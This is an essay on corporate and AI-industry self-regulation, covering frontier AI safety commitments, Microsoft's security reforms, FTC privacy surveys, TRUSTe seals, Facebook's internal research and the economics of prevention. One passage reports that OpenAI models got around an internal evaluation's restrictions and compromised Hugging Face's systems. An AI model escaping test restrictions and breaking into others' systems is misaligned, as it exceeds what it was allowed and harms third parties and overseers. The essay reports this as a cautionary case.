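# Self-regulation by technology companies and AI developers: why responsibility has come late, and whether it can be relied upon

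## What self-regulation is, and what relying on it means

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces the rules for its own conduct. Stockbrokers inspect one another's books through a common association, advertisers run a body that rules on misleading claims, and sports leagues punish players who bet. Governments often welcome such arrangements because people in a trade know it better than inspectors do, and because there are few inspectors. The usual reason to distrust self-regulation is that a company's decisions can harm people who have no dealings with it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and a company that does not pay for it has less reason to prevent it.

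Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, single out large developers through provisions that, according to Lawfare, depend on annual sales of $500 million or more. Several developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will test their own models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. A framework typically names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The US federal government leaves most of this to the companies, and it confirmed that choice in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

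### Acting before harm and acting after it

A company shows proactive responsibility when it looks for possible harms and acts on them before they occur and before anyone compels it, and reactive responsibility when it acts only after damage, exposure or outside pressure. The distinction depends on when and under what pressure the company acts, not on its thoroughness or motive. A manufacturer that recalls a product after a newspaper exposes a defect is reactive, however generous the recall. One that finds the same defect in its own laboratory and fixes it is proactive, even if it mainly wanted to keep its insurance premiums down.

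A fix that follows a rival's accident is harder to classify as proactive or reactive. After the deadly chemical accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984, leaders of the chemical industry faced a growing public outcry and concluded that the whole industry had to improve. They wrote codes for environmental, health and safety management, under the name Responsible Care, and required members of the trade association to agree to them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* calls this one of the most proactive programs of its time. That is a fair description of what the codes covered, but the program was a reaction to a disaster and a public outcry, even though most of the firms that signed had not had the accident themselves.

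If a firm reads about a rival's accident and checks its own valves that week, the check is proactive for that firm, because it has caused no harm yet and nobody is pressing it. But the industry as a whole has still learned from damage. American nuclear operators likewise set up their own self-regulatory body after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, as Thomas (2026) recalls in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Learning from another firm's accident is a decent method when the first accident is small. But Thomas points out that AI companies themselves warn of harms that are irreversible and that no payment could compensate for. If those warnings are right, waiting for a rival's accident is a poor plan for everyone.

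### One promise under four arrangements

Self-regulation and government regulation lie on a spectrum. A company can promise "we will test before release" in nearly the same words anywhere along it, but how binding the promise is varies greatly.

| Arrangement | Who writes the promise | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm's rule | The company | The company's own staff | Embarrassment, possibly a lawsuit |
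| An industry code | Competitors together, often through a trade body | The trade body, an outside auditor, or nobody | Bad publicity or expulsion, if anything |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, subject to a regulator's approval | An internal compliance group, which the regulator audits | Legal penalties |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or regulator | The regulator or an independent auditor | Legal penalties, and the regulator can block the release |

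A company can change a rule it set for itself. Thomas gives two recent cases. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. A company that breaks a promise may still be held liable in court. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how voluntary promises can become industry best practice, which can then support a negligence suit against a company that falls short of it. That liability is uncertain, and it comes after someone has been harmed.

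When an industry adopts a code, competitors make the same promise, so each firm has less fear of being the only careful one. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992) describes two old obstacles. Firms can free-ride, benefiting from the industry's better reputation without the expense of complying, and antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky. AI developers have made several joint promises, beginning with the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for them to adopt internal controls, admit independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment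 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) largely welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

Two months later, ten AI companies and several governments signed a declaration known as the Paris call, which includes a promise to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise. A code backed by real testing would need a body to do the tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September, based on a model that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had borrowed from American stockbroking.

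Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and the law backs them. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposes that government compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. Citizens' groups may comment before a regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for an internal compliance group independent enough to find fault, and government inspectors spend most of their time checking that the group is independent and tough. If the testing promise were enforced this way, a developer would design its own tests and its own compliance staff would judge the results. If management released a model over their objection, the head of compliance would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) uses a broader term, meta-regulation, for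 any deliberate effort to induce firms to create their own internal regulations.

Finance has an industry-wide version of this. American brokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes binding rules, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. The Reason Foundation's *Challenging Government-Sponsored Private Regulation of Competitors* objects to calling such an arrangement self-regulation, because once a private body holds coercive power, some people in an industry are regulating others, possibly their competitors. The word "self" does obscure the difference between a firm imposing rules on itself and a large firm imposing them on a small one.

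Under direct regulation, the company no longer writes its own rules. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* outlines a minimum for AI: developers must meet a safety standard, an independent body must audit them against it before deployment, a regulator must have the authority to block a model that fails, and incidents must be reported after release. Drug regulators can already keep a product off the market, even after its maker has spent a fortune developing it.

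In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a government can move between these arrangements. They draw a pyramid with self-regulation at the base, enforced self-regulation above it and direct command at the top. A government should start at the base and make clear that it will move up if industry abuses the privilege. They think self-regulation works because of this threat. Their evidence is suggestive at most. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster that had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or taking over a bank, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest.

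### Obeying the law, and ethics washing

Self-regulation consists of rules and practices that companies or industries adopt by choice, so product testing required by statute does not count. The FTC, the American agency for competition and consumer protection, gives the example of a sports league punishing athletes who fight or bet. Their conduct may break no law, but it damages the sport, and the league can act where government cannot or should not. The same document can be partly required and partly voluntary. Several American states now require AI companies to describe and publish their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but the companies still decide much of what those documents promise.

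Talk of ethics can also help companies avoid regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, calls this "ethics washing", a phrase he took from a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner argues that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had come to see ethics as an easier alternative, and that companies welcomed this. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

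Wagner did not conclude that all such commitments are empty, and he offered six minimum criteria for a serious one. The company should:

- engage early and regularly with everyone whom the technology affects
- provide for independent oversight from outside
- make its decision procedures transparent
- keep a stable list of standards and justify why it chose those
- never let ethics stand in for fundamental rights
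- state how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict

The list helps identify self-regulation that is only for show, but it includes no penalty, so a company could meet all six criteria and lose nothing by breaking its word. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warns that critics who have seen through a few ethics boards can come to treat moral reasoning itself as a public relations tool.

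A company is ethics washing, then, when it uses a promise to make law look unnecessary. By late 2026 that description fits some leading developers poorly. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to mandate risk assessments and audits and government to have the power to block releases. Suspicion has therefore shifted to the regulation such developers ask for. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that regulation is bent to serve the companies it is meant to restrain, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot.

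### Reliance, and three questions about it

Relying on self-regulation for a risk means having no other safeguard that would stop the harm if the company failed. By this definition, a person can welcome a company's rules without relying on them. For example, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories ask all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with outside verification, but say they do not see this as a replacement for government action.

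In financial reporting, nobody means to rely on the company alone. Nitin Gupta, who chairs India's National Financial Reporting Authority, counts five lines of defence in Singh (2026), *Audit can't replace a lender's due diligence*: the managers who prepare the accounts, the internal auditors, the audit committee, the external auditors and the regulator. He says that none of them carries the whole responsibility, but also that the entire process builds on figures that management supplies. A second safeguard reduces reliance on the company only if it would still work after the company has failed, and an auditor who sees only what managers choose to show may fail when they do.

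Courts are a doubtful safeguard in this sense. A judgment compensates victims after the harm is done, if the company can pay, and Thomas expects that it could not after a true catastrophe. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make a company more careful beforehand, but the public is then still relying on the company's own care to prevent the harm, though with somewhat better reason.

Whether it is reasonable to rely on a company's promise to regulate itself depends on whether the company will keep the promise when doing so is against its interests, whether keeping it would be enough to prevent the harm, and whether the company is entitled to make the decision. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

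Companies sometimes keep promises that cost them money, even when nobody is watching. Braithwaite, whose research drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, met a quality control director at a drug company that had rejected a batch for being slightly too strong. The American drug regulator would probably never have noticed. The director said the firm gave up the batch to show employees that specifications must always be followed. But Braithwaite thought such cases were limited. He argued that voluntary programs stop violations that cost the company money, those that cost it nothing, and a few that are profitable in the short term, but that companies commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them more than short-term profit. He wrote that corporations may be more capable than government of regulating their business, but are not necessarily more willing.

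A kept promise can also fail to prevent harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could keep a promise to test before release and still cause that harm, because it happened during testing and the promise doesn't cover how safely to test. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

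Even when a company behaves well, there is still the question of whether it was entitled to make the decision. In late 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model for six weeks, by Amodei's own account. Even if the delay was expensive and exactly long enough, people outside the company carried part of the risk and had no say in how long the delay should be, or whether there should be one. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, asks how to ensure that laboratories make decisions oriented toward the public interest. A company might do that and still have no right to make the decision. Amodei's own proposal would move part of the choice outside the company by having Congress outline a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one.

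## How software, privacy and social media companies responded to harm

The technology industry's reputation for acting late rests largely on three disputes. Customers complained that its software was insecure. Regulators found that websites gathered personal data without telling anyone. Later, parents, researchers and United Nations investigators blamed social media for harming its users and, in Myanmar, people who may never have used it. The companies' responses differed considerably in how early they came and how long they lasted.

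### Microsoft after the worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. In July 2001 a worm named Code Red infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in under fourteen hours. Another worm, Nimda, spread that September. About a month before the Code Red outbreak, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that worm used, but many customers had not installed it. Fixing flaws one at a time as people reported them could therefore fail even when the fix came before the attack.

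Customers had been unhappy for much longer. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who said that Microsoft had for years patched individual programs without reconsidering the architecture that let attackers in. He said users had been "loudly complaining" about this, and he was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing them.

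On 15 January 2002 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all full-time staff that what he called Trustworthy Computing was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. Gates wrote that when Microsoft faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and that year's computer viruses, but also argued that people would not take up .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet services, unless they trusted it. He cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of the right approach, though The Register replied that Microsoft had made that change only after years of public humiliation.

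Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that Code Red, Nimda and an earlier virus, "I Love You", led Gates to write the memo. But some preventive work was already under way. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, who worked on security at the company, describes an existing team that trained programmers and helped review code while Microsoft was building Windows XP. Before shipping a central part of .NET, another group did "nothing but security" until it was satisfied. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the new program as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, and gave it better odds than the others partly because it came from the top executive. The company therefore already employed people who wanted to prevent flaws, and after the worms they had the chairman's backing.

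Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*. Over the next three years, the company turned these emergency efforts into a standing procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes its steps. During design, programmers build a threat model that lists what an attacker might want from each component, how the attacker could reach it, and a countermeasure for each threat. They also switch off features that most users do not need, so that there is less to attack. While they write the code, automated tools scan it for known kinds of error and test it with malformed input. Before release, a central security team separate from the product group conducts a final review. If that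 review turns up a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to find out why the earlier steps missed them. The procedure became mandatory for any software that would handle personal data, run in an organization or connect to a network.

Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system to go through most of this procedure. Microsoft counted 9 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days, against 40 for Windows 2000 Server over the same period. A later company interview put the first-year drop in critical or important vulnerabilities at 63 percent, and eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reported 24 bulletins against 62. These counts measure different things, and all come from Microsoft, which rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively because it had no severity scale when that system came out. None adjusts for how hard attackers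 were looking for flaws. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to claim that the procedure worked, but the drop is large by every count. The 2003 version of the web server that Code Red had attacked needed one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default.

Most customers did not benefit right away because they were still running older versions. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that it would take several years for the safer systems to make up half of the servers in use, and noted that Microsoft issued two new critical bulletins the night before it launched Windows Server 2003. When a company starts preventing flaws late, both it and its customers still have to deal with the flaws in older products.

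In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features, but that priority did not last. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported on an intrusion in which hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate, and it referred Microsoft back to Gates's memo. A month later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave employees much the same instruction as Gates had.

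By then the American government was trying to get the whole industry to adopt the same habits voluntarily. In May 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that 68 software makers had pledged to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (Security Magazine, *CISA announces secure by design pledges from leading tech providers*, 2024). Microsoft and Google were among the signers (GovCIO Media, *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*). CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* calls for a good-faith effort and is not legally binding. A company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell the agency what went wrong.

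By June 2026 the list had grown to 367 organizations, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), in which the security vendor Bright Defense recommends that software buyers use the list to check suppliers. It is much harder to tell whether the signers' products have become safer. Jack Cable, who helped lead the effort at CISA, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it had "exceeded expectations" at the halfway mark, but he was judging his own program. The signers write their own progress accounts, which CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists with a disclaimer that the agency endorses none of the companies or products. The week after the Gates memo, the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack had proposed a better standard in *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), arguing that trust has to be earned and that Microsoft's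 progress should be judged by results.

### Online privacy and the threat of a law

American companies were allowed several years to regulate themselves on online privacy while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how they were doing. The FTC judged websites by four principles that governments had been developing since 1973. A site should tell visitors what data it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and protect it (security).

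In March 1998, forty FTC staff members reviewed more than 1,400 websites over two weeks. In the sample representing all US commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, 14 percent disclosed anything about how they used it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 sites aimed at children, 89 percent collected personal information from them, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, which passed that year, but held off on requesting one for adults. Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported that Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told the industry to write its own guidelines or risk having Congress do it.

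Companies responded quickly to that threat, at least in what they posted. Georgetown University professor Mary Culnan ran a survey the next year, and the FTC repeated its own in 2000.

| Survey | Sites sampled | Posted any privacy statement | Touched on all four principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 commercial sites of all sizes | 14% | Not measured |
| FTC, 1998 | 111 most popular sites | 71% | Not measured |
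| Culnan, 1999 | Random sample of heavily visited sites | 66% | About 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 random sites from a list of the busiest | 88% | 20% |
| FTC, 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 42% |

The 14 percent figure for 1998 covers commercial sites of every size, while the 88 percent figure for 2000 covers only busy ones, so the two are not directly comparable. Among the most popular sites, where the samples are more comparable, the figure rose from 71 to 100 percent. The last column also reflects a lenient standard. In FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the 20 percent are sites that collect identifying information and, by their own statements, carry out all four principles "at least in part".

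The FTC had put off asking for a general privacy law in 1998 and 1999, each time citing promising industry efforts. In 2000 it recommended one, by three votes to two. Its main complaint was that too few sites had adopted the four principles, so the industry's leaders could not be relied on to bring the rest along. It added that the industry had no adequate means of enforcement. The industry's answer to the enforcement problem was the privacy seal, a badge that a site could display if it met a private organization's rules, but only 8 percent of the random sample had one. The commission could sue a company for breaking a privacy policy but generally could not make it adopt one, so a site that promised nothing ran less legal risk than one that failed to keep its promises.

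Congress never passed the law that the FTC had asked for, and within a few years much of the industry's self-regulation had lapsed. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces what became of the main programs. The Individual Reference Services Group, fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or locating people, announced its formation at an FTC workshop in 1997 and closed in 2001. It said that a financial privacy law had made its rules unnecessary, but Congress had passed that law almost two years earlier, and the law did not cover the group's members. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose backers included IBM, Ford and AT&T, lasted about two years and started an advertising campaign just after the FTC called for legislation.

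The Network Advertising Initiative's membership rose and fell with the FTC's attention. Twelve companies that tracked people across websites formed the group in 1999, when the FTC was looking into their business. By 2002, the FTC had turned its attention elsewhere and the group had two members. Its principles required audits, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. When the FTC took up the subject again in 2008, the group published new principles and its membership grew.

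Gellman and Dixon conclude that the industry wrote these codes to avoid regulation and dropped the codes once that threat had passed. The timing is consistent with this, but the dot-com crash happened in the same years and must have made any voluntary expense easier to cut. Gellman and Dixon also count a program's disappearance as proof that it failed, and they leave out TRUSTe, the best-known seal program, which survived. They say they do not advocate regulation and object only to repeating the same kind of self-regulation. In *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, Rubinstein lists similar complaints from other critics, including weak versions of the four principles and too little incentive for companies to take part.

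TRUSTe's survival does not help the industry's case much. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the safety of sites with and without its seal, using test results from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the web's most visited sites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail came back, and installed each program a site offered on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) failed, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it.

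Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the customers who most want a product are the ones the seller should least want. A dishonest site gains more from a badge of honesty than a site that people already trust does, so if the badge is easy to get, dishonest sites will apply for it. TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, and it collected fees of up to $7,999 a year from the companies it certified. In ten years it had revoked two certificates, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 called for a change by the company concerned. Edelman used each site's later conduct as a guide to its earlier conduct, and estimated that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were bad sites, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members eight years later.

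TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes rated honest sites as untrustworthy. It had also publicly expelled a company, Gratis Internet, that New York's attorney general later sued. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A larger problem with his comparison is that TRUSTe's rules for its website seal didn't cover bundled software or the volume of email, so a company could meet all the seal's requirements and still fail his test, though few visitors would have known about these limits. To check whether certified sites failed more often only because they were more complicated, Edelman compared only sites with email forms or downloads, and the difference remained.

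By the time TRUSTe replied to Edelman, two of the four companies he had named were no longer in its program. Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe in a comment under the reply, said this was because he had pointed them out. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly review it promised in more than a thousand cases, and TRUSTe settled.

The Better Business Bureau vetted applicants more closely for its rival seal, BBBOnLine, and only 3 of the 287 sites with that seal failed Edelman's test. The sample is too small to show that the seal was a sign of quality, but it was at least not a sign of an untrustworthy site. The seal was also slow to obtain and attracted few companies. The bureau closed it to new applicants in 2007, while the laxer seal stayed in business.

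Do Not Track gave the industry another chance to regulate itself. It was a signal that a web browser could send to ask a site not to track the user around the internet. FTC staff suggested in 2010 that such a mechanism could come from legislation or, potentially, from "robust, enforceable self-regulation" (quoted by Gellman and Dixon). Browser makers added the signal, and a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, tried to agree on how sites should respond to it. The group could not agree on what counted as tracking. Advertisers had promised in 2012 to respect a browser signal, but when Microsoft switched it on by default, they objected that a default was not a user's choice. The objection had some merit, but users had not chosen to be tracked either. The main advertising alliance left the talks in 2013, the working group closed in 2019 because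 too few sites had adopted the standard, and Mozilla removed the setting from its Firefox browser in 2025. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law requires businesses to honor it.

### What Facebook knew

The effects of a social media feed are harder to observe from outside than a server outage, which Microsoft's customers could see for themselves, or a privacy policy, which the FTC could read. For years, social media companies had the best evidence about those effects.

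In January 2018 Facebook changed the formula that ranks posts in each user's feed to favor posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. The company said that passive scrolling seemed bad for people's well-being and that talking with friends seemed good for it. Facebook seemed to be taking responsibility proactively, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

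In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the *Wall Street Journal* documents showing that the company had changed its ranking formula partly because it was worried that users were commenting and posting less. After the change, Facebook's researchers found that the formula rewarded outrage, because angry posts draw comments and shares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted toward attacks as a result. Staff proposed giving less weight to the likelihood that strangers would keep resharing a post. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if this would materially reduce the interactions that the formula was designed to produce. Facebook replied that its ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that it employed teams to limit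 the damage because any formula will promote some objectionable material.

The same documents included research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook answered that the figure concerned girls who already had such issues, and that on eleven of twelve problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This was a fair correction to some of the headlines. All of these results, reassuring or not, are weak evidence of Instagram's effects because they came from asking teenagers what they thought the app did to them. But the company considered the question serious enough to study repeatedly, and it did not publish the answers until after the leak.

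From 2013 onward, researchers and local activists warned Facebook that people in Myanmar were using it to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the company's content reviewers could speak Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Facebook then commissioned a human-rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence, and by the end of that year it had about a hundred reviewers who spoke the country's languages. The consultancy also concluded that Facebook alone could not fix the conditions behind the violence. The army did not need Facebook to carry out the killing, so nobody can say how much of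 it better moderation would have prevented. But hiring reviewers who could read the posts was an obvious step, and Facebook hired most of them after the expulsions.

Juries began to weigh claims about harm to minors in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, which was a test case for a large group of similar lawsuits. The same week a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case over child safety, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta disputed both verdicts and argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Meta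 had already made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in September 2024, about a year after dozens of states sued it.

### Remembered failures and unrecorded successes

All three histories are famous because something went wrong. Companies that acted in time did not end up in a scandal, so famous scandals would show companies acting late even if most companies act in time. Lipner and Howard had a smaller version of this problem at Microsoft. They believed that threat modeling was the most valuable part of their procedure, but bug counts understated its value because much of its benefit came from preventing flaws before programmers wrote them.

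The surviving records are also skewed against companies that studied their own harms. Facebook looks bad partly because it paid researchers to find out whether its products did harm, and they wrote down what they found. A competitor that did no such research would have had none to leak, and a sensible executive who followed the Instagram story might decide to study less. Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. The activists who wrote to Facebook about Myanmar were right, but the company was receiving complaints about many countries, and how negligent it was depends partly on how many equally alarming complaints came to nothing, which is not public. Still, Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers, too few to judge whether the warnings about Myanmar were sound.

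Some of the evidence avoids these objections. The FTC drew random samples of websites without knowing which had mistreated anyone, and Edelman tested half a million sites, most of which had never drawn a complaint. Both found self-regulation inadequate among ordinary companies, so the result does not depend on selecting companies known for misconduct. But they measured only what privacy policies covered and whether sites sent spam or spyware. The rise, collapse and revival of the Network Advertising Initiative is also useful because it shows effort within a single industry rising and falling with the pressure on it.

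Technology companies, then, do not always wait for damage before they act. Microsoft had people working on prevention before the worms, and Facebook was studying its own effects before anyone forced it to. But in these cases the large and costly changes came after outside pressure, and where the pressure faded, the effort usually did too. Every company here was under some pressure for most of the period, so the cases provide little evidence of what companies do without it, and examples of early restraint have to come from elsewhere. The cases also cannot show that a law would have worked better, since Congress never passed the one the FTC proposed for adults' privacy.

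A fairer test would be to choose companies before their results were known, record what each had promised, and check all of them later. CISA's pledge could have served as such a test, because it had a public list of signers and a one-year deadline, but the signers report on themselves. AI developers have also published dated promises, and outsiders have done some of the checking.

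## Why preventing harm early often does not pay

Outside pressure moved Microsoft, Facebook and the advertising networks largely because it made carelessness more expensive. Economists similarly explain late action by saying that a company compares the cost of preventing a harm with the often small part of the harm it expects to pay for. Companies can therefore act late even when their managers are neither wicked nor shortsighted.

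### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a company finds a flaw in a program with a million users. Each user has a 2 percent chance of losing $50 because of it, so the expected harm is $1 per user, or $1 million in total. Fixing the flaw for $300,000 would leave the company and its users better off overall. But if the company expects to bear only 10 percent of the harm, through refunds, lost customers and lawsuits, the flaw costs it $100,000, and fixing it would leave the company $200,000 worse off. The company would fix the flaw only if it expected to bear more than 30 percent of the harm.

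A company is sometimes right to leave a flaw unfixed. If the repair cost $2 million and prevented less than that in harm, it would waste money even if the company bore all of the harm. Leaving a known flaw unfixed is therefore not proof of negligence.

Cash machine fraud offers some evidence that companies are more careful when they bear more of the harm. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson describes an earlier survey of fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud. The banking systems surely differed in other ways too, but this result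 is hard to explain if security depends only on budgets.

The incentive is even weaker when the victims are not customers. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer owners might gladly spend $100 on software that protects their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. A software company therefore can't recover the expense of preventing such attacks by raising its price. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner does not pay for all the smoke. It also describes a proposal from 2000 to trade credits for security flaws as governments trade carbon credits.

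### Safety that buyers cannot see

In the example, the flaw hurts the company's own customers. The repair would cost 30 cents per user and save each of them $1 on average, so they should be willing to pay for it. But they cannot tell a repaired program from a flawed one.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed such a market with the example of used cars. In Anderson's simple version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

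With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. Nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

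Software still sells because buyers can judge its price and features well enough, and companies compete on those. But a company that spends more than its rivals on safety that buyers cannot see cannot charge more for it. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge by the average quality of all sellers, most of the reward for one seller's good quality goes to the whole group.

Guarantees, brand names and licensing can all help, as Akerlof pointed out. Independent testing can too, depending on who pays for it. Anderson notes that the American government used to run its own security evaluations because it meant to use the products itself. Under a European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller instead chose and paid a commercial laboratory, and could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations of this kind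 and found none of them satisfactory, though one would expect disputed evaluations to be worse than most. TRUSTe's privacy seal had a similar weakness.

### Markets that reward speed

Prevention also takes time, and some markets favor the company that grows first. Anderson gives three reasons this happens in information technology. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it costly to switch. One company therefore tends to get most of the market. Anderson called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational under these conditions. A new platform also needs outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder.

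Now suppose that repairing the flaw also delays the release, and the company loses profit while it waits. It has to weigh the cost of the repair and the lost profit against its share of the $1 million.

| Profit lost to delay | Total cost of prevention to the company | Share of the harm at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | 30% |
| $200,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| $500,000 | $800,000 | 80% |
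| $700,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| $900,000 | $1,200,000 | No share is high enough |

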